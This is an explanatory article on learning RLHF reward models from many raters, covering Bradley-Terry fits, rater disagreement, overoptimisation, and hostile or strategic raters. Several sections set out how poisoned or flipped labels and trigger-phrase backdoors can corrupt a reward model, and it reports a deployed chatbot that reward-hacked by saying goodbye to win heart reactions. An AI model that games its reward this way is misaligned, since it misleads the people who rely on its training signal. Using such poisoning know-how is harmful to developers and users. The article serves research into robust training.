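# Learning a reward from several raters, some of whom may be biased or hostile

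## Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on judgements of its outputs instead of on a hand-written definition of success. Developers use it for chatbots because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can pick the better of two replies. The method converts many such picks into a numerical score, the reward, and then trains the system to produce outputs that score well. The picks come from many people, and increasingly from other AI models. These sources disagree and make mistakes, and a few may try to sabotage the training, but the standard mathematics assumes that every pick came from a single source.

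A *rater* is any source of feedback, whether a paid annotator, an expert, a user of the product or an AI model acting as judge. A *comparison* is a rater's statement that one of two outputs is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its present form. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then judged several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each. About an hour of judging was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers had no reward function.

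The procedure has three steps, which developers usually repeat in a loop:

1. The *policy*, which is the model under training, generates two or more outputs for the same prompt, and raters compare them.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each output a score, so that its scores agree with the comparisons as far as possible. For chatbots it is usually a language model with a new final layer that returns one number instead of text.
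3. Developers train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is needed because raters are too slow to judge everything the agents do. In the 2017 experiments, raters judged less than 1% of the agents' behavior, and the reward model scored the rest.

The third step can work in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters a little at a time in the direction of higher scores. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Either way, developers try to limit how far the outputs drift from those of the starting policy. They measure the drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every output the same probability and grows as they part. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write the problem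 as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le K,$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model, $\pi_0$ the starting policy and $K$ a budget for drift, averaged over prompts. Best-of-n sampling spends about $\log n - (n-1)/n$ of that budget, so picking the best of 8,192 outputs costs roughly 8 units.

If several raters judged the same output, someone has to combine their answers, for instance by majority vote, before the reward model is fitted. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) puts this step between the first and second steps of the pipeline, though short descriptions often leave it out. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons, so they inherit most of the same difficulties.

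### The Bradley-Terry model and its fit

To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how a rater's choice depends on the rewards of the two outputs. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the probability of preferring A to B depend on the difference in reward alone:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

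The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two options have equal reward, the rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-reward option is 73% for a reward gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

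Predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same number to the reward of every output for a prompt doesn't change them. The reward therefore has no natural zero, and scores for different prompts need not be comparable. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, when they used low average scores to find difficult prompts. The scores often reflected the length of the conversation or other matters of style.

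Fitting the model means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). This is the same as minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^{+}$ the output that the rater preferred and $y_i^{-}$ the other one. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, this is logistic regression on reward differences.

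Suppose that raters compare the same two outputs 100 times and choose A 60 times. If $\Delta$ is the unknown reward gap, the log-likelihood is $60 \log \sigma(\Delta) + 40 \log(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$. Its slope, $60 - 100\,\sigma(\Delta)$, is zero when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.6$, which gives $\Delta = \log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. A 90:10 split gives a gap of about 2.2. If all 100 choices go to A, no finite gap maximizes the likelihood, because every increase in $\Delta$ makes the data more probable.

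In practice, the fit therefore has to be constrained, for example by penalizing extreme parameters. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the right answer is obvious. Under that assumption, the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, and the 60:40 split implies a gap of 0.45 instead of 0.41.

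In practice, a pair of outputs seldom gets more than a handful of comparisons, and often gets only one. The reward model can still be fitted because a single neural network scores every output, so labels on one pair also change the scores of similar outputs. This lets the model score outputs that no rater has seen, but it also means that a batch of bad labels can affect the scores of outputs that the raters who gave them never judged.

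### Overoptimisation

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those the raters compared. Training searches for the outputs that score highest, and it finds both good outputs and outputs whose scores are too high. With enough searching, it can end up favouring the overscored outputs over the good ones. *Overoptimisation* is training or searching against a learned reward until the score rises while real quality stalls or falls. People also call it reward hacking, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

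Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of paid human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. This score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$.

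Ordinary random noise would not produce the fall. Gao and colleagues consider a learned score equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, the true reward rises on average by half a point for each extra point of learned score, so it grows more slowly than the score but never falls. A fall requires other kinds of error, such as errors that grow in unusual regions of output space or that favour some feature of the output. In this experiment the gold model labelled every pair correctly according to its own scores, so all the error came from the fit. Human labels also contain errors, which a perfect fit would reproduce.

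More comparisons help, but slowly. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that, roughly, no policy can improve on its starting point by more than a constant times $\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. They tested the prediction over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the peak gain grew much as predicted. A plain $\log M$ curve fitted the smallest reward model nearly as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The pattern also held when they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed about a third of them. This is reassuring about random errors by honest raters, but it is little evidence about a rater who errs in the same direction every time.

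The same problem occurs in deployed products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta chatbot trained partly on a model that predicts whether users will react to a message with a heart. Users often leave hearts on closing messages, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most strongly optimised version said goodbye for no reason, sometimes at every turn. It earned 28% more hearts, so the reward model had predicted its raters well, but its helpfulness score from a separate reward model fell by 16%. Nie and colleagues describe a version that failed more plainly. The reward model trained on user conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, yet in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats win rates above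 65% as a warning. Other defences include stopping training early and scoring with several reward models at once.

### One reward function for every label

The loss that developers minimise is a sum over comparisons, and nothing in it records who made which one. A single function $r_\theta$ has to account for them all. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) spells out the premise: there exists one reward function from which the preference probabilities for every prompt and every pair follow. Differences between annotators violate it. The same premise is present in the usual description of how feedback arises. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the standard account as

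$$y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i),$$

in which a human $\mathcal{H}$, with one reward function, looks at example $x_i$ and returns feedback $y_i$ subject to random noise $\epsilon_i$. If two people answer differently, the noise term is the only place for the difference to go. Christiano and colleagues likewise write of "the human", although contractors supplied their labels.

The 60:40 split could come from 100 raters who all find the outputs nearly equal and would each choose A six times in ten, or from 60 raters who are certain of A and 40 who are certain of B. A *pooled fit* is one reward model fitted to all the labels with no record of who gave which. It returns a gap of 0.41 for both panels, though nobody in the second panel has a preference that mild.

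The pooled fit also assumes that all raters are equally careful. Aouad and colleagues include a noise scale $\beta$ in the model, so that the probability depends on $(r(A) - r(B))/\beta$, and comparisons determine only that ratio. A 60:40 split may come from a small difference in reward that raters judged carefully or a large one that they judged carelessly. With one $\beta$ for the whole dataset, a careless rater's label counts as much as a careful rater's.

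According to Coyne, whether this simplification is reasonable depends on the raters' role. If designers hire raters to extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine, that judgement is the only target, and disagreement can be treated as statistical noise. If the raters are there as evidence of what a community thinks, the spread of opinion is part of what the designers want to know. If the raters have authority to decide, as representatives of the public, the method of combining their votes needs a moral argument as well as a statistical one.

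Most disagreement between raters in real data does not look like error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets where three to five people had judged each pair. Raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers sorted a sample of these cases by hand and found that over three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Reward models fitted to such labels still scored one output above the other by about as much on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even when the training data included the dissenting labels.

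In one experiment, however, conflicting labels did no visible harm. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of outputs, then compared reward models trained on unanimous pairs only, on all labels, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. On unanimous test pairs, all three models predicted the preferred output about 71% of the time, compared with 67% without this training. But the test left out the pairs on which people disagreed, so it doesn't show whose preferences the models learned for those pairs.

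### Who the raters are

RLHF now uses several kinds of rater, not all of them human, and a single product may combine them. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of reward in current training as human preferences, AI evaluators and checkable outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests. For Meta's chat characters, the main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. Users' behaviour, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to keep talking, helped to select training examples, and AI judges checked the results for faults such as a preachy tone. Han and colleagues combined users' heart reactions with comparisons from expert annotators, and they describe user feedback as sparse and "occasionally adversarial". *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, a 2026 paper on weighting training examples, describes preference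 data as noisy and often produced by AI judges.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues compiled an early list of problems with raters. Some panels are unrepresentative. OpenAI had reported that roughly half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34, and it had selected raters for agreement with its researchers' judgements. Some raters hold harmful biases, and a policy trained on their approval may repeat their opinions. A malicious rater who can talk freely with the model could plant a backdoor by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a chosen trigger phrase appears. They thought it unclear how feasible this attack was, but noted that a similar one had already worked against instruction tuning, a related form of training, with very few poisoned examples.

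## Feedback as a draw from a population of raters

Casper and colleagues regard the standard account of feedback, a single human plus some noise, as misspecified. In an appendix, they replace the single human with a joint distribution of people whose behaviour varies with time and context. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, had already argued that models of human feedback need to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A small change of notation achieves most of this by separating how each rater answers from who gets to answer.

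### The model

Feedback arrives in rounds. In round $t$:

1. An item $x_t$ arrives, which here means a prompt with two outputs to compare.
2. The collection process draws a rater $e_t$ from a distribution $q_t(e \mid x_t)$, which may depend on the round and on the item.
3. The rater gives a label $y_t$, which is a draw from that rater's own response distribution $p_e(y \mid x_t)$.

Anyone who sees the items and the labels but not the raters sees draws from the mixture

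$$P_t(y \mid x) = \sum_e q_t(e \mid x)\, p_e(y \mid x).$$

If the share of labels for output A rises, either some raters have changed their answers or the panel has changed, and the mixture alone cannot show which.

When $q_t$ puts all its weight on one rater, the sum has a single term, so $P_t = p_e$. Adding the Bradley-Terry assumption gives the standard single-source model.

When $q_t$ stays the same from round to round, the panel is a fixed mixture. Labels on an item are then independent draws with constant probabilities, and the share for A settles at the average of the raters' probabilities. Most theory about diverse raters assumes this case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each rater a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every output and a personal Bradley-Terry model, so that

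$$P(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(A) - u(B))\big)\big],$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that choices follow utilities more closely.

In a changing mixture, $q_t$ drifts over time, for example because staff leave or a product launches in a new country. If an item comes up equally often throughout the collection period, its pooled labels look like draws from a fixed mixture with the time-averaged weights. A pooled fit then describes the average panel over that period, which may not resemble the panel at the start or the end.

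Finally, an adversary may choose part of the mixture:

$$q_t = (1-\varepsilon)\, q_t^0 + \varepsilon\, a_t,$$

where $q_t^0$ is the ordinary panel and the adversary picks $a_t$ after seeing all earlier items and labels. The history is useful to the adversary because it shows which pairs are close. Suppose that honest raters choose A 52% of the time. Labels for B from the adversary need to make up only 4% of the total on that pair to put B ahead. On a pair where honest raters choose A 90% of the time, the adversary needs more than 44%.

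*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example. Others are the instructions the rater was following, a fact available to the rater but not to the model, and a momentary lapse of judgement. The same mathematics covers them all, with $e$ standing for the context instead of the person.

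### Noisy, biased, strategic and hostile raters

A label can only be wrong relative to some target reward $r^*$, which might represent the designers' own judgement or the average utility of the people the system will serve.

A *noisy* rater leans the right way on every pair but not reliably. In symbols, $p_e(A \succ B) > 1/2$ whenever $r^*(A) > r^*(B)$. One common formula, which *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) takes from earlier work on combining rankings, gives each rater a precision $\gamma_e$:

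$$p_e(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\gamma_e\,(r^*(A) - r^*(B))\big).$$

For a reward gap of 2, a rater with a precision of 1 picks the better output 88% of the time, and one with a precision of 0.2 picks it 60% of the time. In either case, the majority label is correct given enough independent labels on the same pair.

A *biased* rater tends to choose the wrong answer in some kinds of pairs, so more labels from the same rater only make that answer look more certain. Casper and colleagues give the example of annotators who must select text that satisfies certain constraints and may come to prefer evasive, uninformative answers.

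A *strategic* rater misreports to move the final policy towards their own preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines such a rater as one who has a true reward parameter $\theta_e$ but labels according to another parameter $\tilde\theta_e$, because the resulting policy scores better under $\theta_e$. The labels still follow a Bradley-Terry model, so they look like the honest labels of somebody with different tastes.

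A *hostile* rater chooses labels to make the final policy worse under the target. A well-designed rule can, at least in principle, leave a strategic rater with nothing to gain from lying, but it can only limit the damage a hostile rater does.

A sincere zealot is a hard case for these definitions. Suppose a rater thinks every answer about food should argue against eating meat, and always prefers the output that does so more. This rater reports honestly and wants to improve the system, so the labels are neither strategic nor hostile. The rater is biased if the target is the designers' judgement, but not if the target is the average utility of a population that includes the zealot, whose unusual opinion then counts as much as anyone else's. A saboteur who pushed the same message would give the same labels, so an algorithm that receives only labels has to treat the two alike. If the developers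 later changed their rule, though, the zealot would go on labelling in the same way, while the saboteur would look for a way around it.

The second is a careless expert, who knows the right answer to every pair but reads only 40% of them. Casper and colleagues point out that raters are often paid per example and so have a reason to cut corners. If the expert clicks at random on the other 60%, the labels are right 70% of the time, and the expert is a noisy rater. The precision formula still describes this rater badly, because it predicts few mistakes on easy pairs and many on close ones, while the expert is wrong 30% of the time on both.

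Suppose instead that the expert picks the longer output whenever they haven't read the pair. On pairs where the shorter output is better, the labels are right only 40% of the time, so the expert is biased even though they could label every pair correctly if they read it. Picking the left-hand output on unread pairs would do less harm, because developers can shuffle the order and turn that habit into random noise.

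### Contaminated raters and contaminated labels

*Contamination* is the share of the input that may be arbitrary, counted in either raters or labels. Suppose 100 raters supply 10,000 labels. If five of them are hostile and work fast enough to supply 600 labels each, contamination is 5% of raters but 30% of labels.

A pooled fit gives every label equal weight, so raters who supply more labels have more influence. Suppose that the honest raters choose A over B 70% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 0.85, and that the five hostile raters always choose B. If the hostile raters had supplied 5% of the labels, A would still win 66.5% of comparisons, and the gap would fall to 0.69. If they supplied 30%, A would win only 49%, and the fit would put B slightly ahead. A method that gives each rater one vote would limit the hostile raters to 5% of the votes in both cases, but it needs a record of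 who gave each label and some assurance that no one holds many accounts.

The work that Kleine Buening and colleagues review mostly assumes that an adversary may alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ of samples, so its guarantees depend on the share of corrupted labels rather than the share of hostile raters. Some of this work lets the adversary only flip preferences, and some also lets it change the outputs being compared. A guarantee for 10% of labels offers no protection in the example above, because the one hostile rater in 20 supplies more than 10% of the labels.

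Averages can hide this kind of concentration. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare AI models, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). Users averaged fewer than three votes each, but that average doesn't show how many votes the busiest users cast.

Contamination can also vary between subjects, because $q_t$ depends on the item. Hostile raters who can choose what to rate might supply only 1% of all labels. If they all choose a subject that accounts for 2% of the labels, they supply half the labels on that subject.

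### What a pooled fit estimates

A mixture of Bradley-Terry raters is usually not a Bradley-Terry rater. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that pooled data fit the model exactly when the odds of choosing A over B equal $h(A)/h(B)$ for some positive function $h$. Odds must then multiply along a chain. If raters choose A over B and B over C, each at odds of 3:2, they must choose A over C at odds of 9:4, or 69% of the time. Suppose 60% of raters rank the outputs A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A. All three pairs then split 60:40, which no assignment of rewards can reproduce.

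The fit still returns scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank outputs by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The proof is short in the version that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Fix a prompt, and let $D$ be the distribution that supplies the outputs for comparison. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score $r(a)$ is zero, which means that

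$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(a) - r(c))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\big[P(a \succ c)\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(a).$$

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for $a$, and the right-hand side is $a$'s win rate in the data. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every output, so an output with a higher score always has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that the comparisons came from a single Bradley-Terry model. The identity holds without that assumption, so it also applies to raters who disagree.

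The result does have other conditions:

- The number of comparisons is unlimited.
- Each output has its own score, free of the others.
- Both outputs in a pair come independently from the same distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues take all pairs to be equally likely.
- A finite best fit exists, or the developers add a penalty on large scores to ensure one.

Borda count can rank one output above another that a majority of raters prefer. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60:40, but B beats C every time, so B's average win rate is 70%, against 60% for A and 20% for C. In the pooled fit, B scores about 0.3 above A. Without C in the data, A would score 0.41 above B.

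Nobody ranks C first, and it might just be a clumsier wording of B, yet including it changes the winner. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the result can depend on how many of them enter the comparisons. The policy generates the outputs, so their distribution also shifts during training, and Borda counts can change even when the raters don't. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs in crowded regions, but developers must decide when two answers are close.

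Developers can change the rule without noticing. Many replace the individual labels on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the reward. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the three-output example, this puts A first again.

Real reward models don't satisfy the second condition, since one set of parameters scores every output. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a linear reward model can then rank one output below another even when every rater prefers the first. The model is fitted to all the comparisons at once, so it may get the unanimous pair wrong to match others that affect the loss more. Real data often break the third condition too. In simulations where strong items were mostly compared with other strong items, *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) found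 that Borda-type scores mainly reflected how items did against their neighbours, and ranked the whole set poorly. The theorem is therefore a good guide to which way a pooled fit resolves disagreement, but it doesn't predict a deployed reward model's exact ranking.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone always picks the output they prefer. B's average utility is higher than A's by $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4$. But the pooled fit depends only on the 60:40 split in choices, so, as before, it scores A higher by 0.41.

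If recruitment then shifts so that A's supporters make up 45% of the sample and B's supporters 55%, the fitted reward model scores B higher than A by $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. No rater has changed an opinion or an answer, and B had the higher average utility all along. A developer who saw only the two reward models might conclude that preferences had reversed.

The example assumes that each rater always chooses the option they prefer. If raters instead followed the Bradley-Terry formula, A's supporters would choose A only 73% of the time because their preference is mild, while B's supporters would almost never choose A. With the original 60:40 panel, A would then win about 44% of comparisons, and the fitted reward would be 0.25 higher for B than for A. Randomness in the choices reveals something about the strength of a preference, because people choose less consistently when their preference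 is weak.

However, the win rate alone doesn't determine which option has the higher average utility. Suppose that in a different panel, 90% of raters prefer B by half a unit and 10% prefer A by 10 units. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this panel also chooses B about 56% of the time, but here A, not B, has the higher average utility, by 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when raters always choose the option they prefer, no method that receives only anonymous comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data.

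They also find that the pooled fit correctly ranks outputs by average utility when differences between raters act like independent noise around that average, with the same distribution for every output and a mild condition on the noise. This assumption is plausible for slips of attention, but it fails when an output matters a great deal to a few people. Their example is a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so a pooled fit learns to leave it out, although the few who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

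Borda count in effect converts a rater's utility for an output into a percentile among that rater's utilities for all outputs. Beyond a certain point, caring more about an output no longer changes its percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous. This limit protects the fit from such raters, but it also discounts serious needs.

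Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. When each rater gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$. With $\beta = 5$, where a rater picks the best possible output over the worst 99% of the time, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average utility. The pooled fit does worse. Its distortion is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, and it can grow exponentially in $\beta$ once developers restrict how far the policy may drift. Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the single score and looks for a policy that no rival policy beats in the raters' comparisons, reaches the $\beta/2$ limit. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they are a poor guide to the loss on a typical one.

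Asking each rater more than once helps distinguish the two earlier panels that both split 60:40. If each rater judges the outputs twice, with independent answers, the nearly indifferent raters repeat their first answer 52% of the time, while the certain but divided raters always do. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed to rank AI models by average utility grows only with $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. The obvious method, which estimates each user's utilities and averages them, needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats. Their proof assumes that the repeated answers are independent, but a person who remembers the first answer may give it again.

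### Predicting a spread of rewards

*Distributional preference learning*, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, keeps the anonymous labels but predicts a range of rewards for each output instead of one number. In the simpler version, the reward model returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each output. It treats the rewards of A and B as independent normal draws, so the probability that a rater prefers A is

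$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded labels, as before. A categorical version spreads probability over a grid of possible rewards. The spread stands for disagreement and other hidden context, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

A single pair of outputs gives little information about the spread. A 60:40 split fixes the fraction inside $\Phi$ at 0.25, but the gap and the spread could both be small or both be large. The method has to infer the spread from how each output compares with many others.

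Siththaranjan and colleagues first compared the ordinary fit with the distributional model on artificial data, where each output was a number from 0 to 1. For outputs below 0.8, every rater's utility equalled the number itself. Outputs of 0.8 or more were contested, with a utility of double the number for half the raters and zero for the other half. The Borda count ranks a contested output with an average utility of 0.9 equal to an uncontested one with a utility of 0.4. The ordinary fit closely followed the Borda count, and the distributional model predicted a wide spread of utilities for the contested outputs.

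Their larger test used a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The researchers combined the two halves without labeling which judgments came from which. They gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one. For an output's risk-averse score, they used the 1st percentile of its predicted reward distribution.

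| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

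The distributional models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks until the researchers applied the risk-averse score. This score improved the results by marking down outputs on which the two sets of labels disagreed, but it lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. The mixture of labels was also detectable in the models. In the mean-and-spread version, the outputs explained 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the two combined. The researchers tested the reward models' choices between ready-made responses and did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

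A risk-averse score is lower when raters disagree, so anyone who can create disagreement about an output can lower its score. This gives some influence to a minority with a real objection, but also to a hostile group.

### AI judges that predict the whole panel

Developers usually train an AI judge to return one verdict that matches the most common human rating. If several people have rated the same item, developers can instead train the judge to reproduce the share of raters who gave each answer. Raters often disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five human raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An AI judge using a graded scale matched the most common human rating 63% of the time when all five agreed, but 34% of the time when only two had chosen it.

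Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, read the judge's probability for each rating directly from the model, then trained the model to bring these probabilities close to the shares of human raters who gave each rating. Their loss combines the KL divergence between the two distributions with a smaller term for the most common rating. Because a handful of raters gives only a rough estimate of the population, they also trained the judge against whichever distribution gives the highest loss within a small distance of the observed one.

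They tested this on two sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, ratings of news summaries, and comparisons between chatbots. Training Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the most common rating gave a divergence from the human distribution of 0.72 on the first set of sentence questions, and their method cut it to 0.31. On the second set it fell from 0.74 to 0.23. The improvements were smaller for summaries (0.74 to 0.52) and chatbot comparisons (0.83 to 0.68). Accuracy at predicting the most common rating, the usual measure, hardly changed, so a judge can get much better at describing disagreement without scoring better on that measure. Most of the gain came from the KL term, since removing it raised the divergence on the second set of sentence questions from 0.23 to 0.78.

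The worst-case step, which Chen and colleagues call adversarial training, guards against error from small samples, and they tested it with random changes to the ratings. It does not defend against hostile raters. If hostile raters supply 30% of the ratings, a judge that matches the panel perfectly will reproduce those ratings in the same proportion.

The scarcity of repeated ratings is a harder limit. When 60% of a population would choose A, the share choosing A in a sample of five raters typically differs from 60% by about 22 percentage points. Chen and colleagues note that most datasets have only one rating per item, and some of their own chatbot comparisons had a single reviewer, so the rating distribution for those comparisons was one person's vote. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) has the same problem with its targets, though its method of matching them takes less computation because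 it leaves the judge model's parameters unchanged and alters its internal state at one layer to change the predicted ratings.

A judge may also produce about the right amount of disagreement for the wrong reasons. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared 14 AI judges and 27 further-trained versions with human raters on Indian-language questions about culture and health. The judges used much less of the scoring range than people did, and their scores varied along a few directions that were largely the same across judges. Training widened the range but barely changed those directions, and none of the training methods tested fully closed the gap with human judgement.

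## Corrupted labels when the rater is not recorded

If a preference dataset doesn't record who gave each label, developers can't check whether the suspicious labels came from the same rater. They can only look for evidence against a label by comparing it with the other labels.

### The damage to a pooled fit

Random labeling errors mostly shrink the fitted reward gap between outputs. Suppose raters choose the better of two outputs 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If someone reverses 10% of the labels at random, the better output wins 68% of the time and the fitted gap falls to 0.78. With 30% reversed, the gap falls to 0.37. The better output stays ahead until half the labels are reversed, when the gap reaches zero.

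In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and fitted two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average score margin between preferred and rejected outputs halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and when 33% were reversed for the larger one. Accuracy, the usual check, hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would probably not have noticed the problem. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% reversed.

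Wu then used the damaged reward models for best-of-n sampling, with 64 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with the model fitted to the original labels. The benefit of choosing among more candidates shrank as corruption rose, and disappeared at 50%. But every damaged model gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew. The original labels also contain errors, so the test measures only the harm from the added errors.

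Which labels are reversed can matter as much as how many. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost vanished, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, found that errors on clear pairs can be disastrous too. They trained simulated robots on comparisons and reversed the pairs with the largest difference in true reward. With 6% of labels reversed, a running robot called HalfCheetah earned 94% of the return it would have earned from training on the true reward. With 12.5% it earned 84%, and with 25% it earned 9%. The results may differ because the robots' damaged policies generated the next round of comparisons, whereas Wu's dataset was fixed.

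Attackers can do more damage with fewer labels if they choose carefully which ones to corrupt. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which corrupting 5% of the data poisoned a language model without being obvious, and other work in which standard methods for training robots failed when 10% of labels were corrupted. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) reviews attacks that steer training towards a policy the attacker has chosen. Some of these attacks only reverse existing labels, so they add no unusual text for a reviewer to find.

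Large errors also happen without an attacker. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by reading examples months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Asking raters to check their own labels may not help much. Wu asked 50 people to compare AI responses and justify their choices, and on some trials presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice the swap on 91% of those trials.

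### Trimmed maximum likelihood

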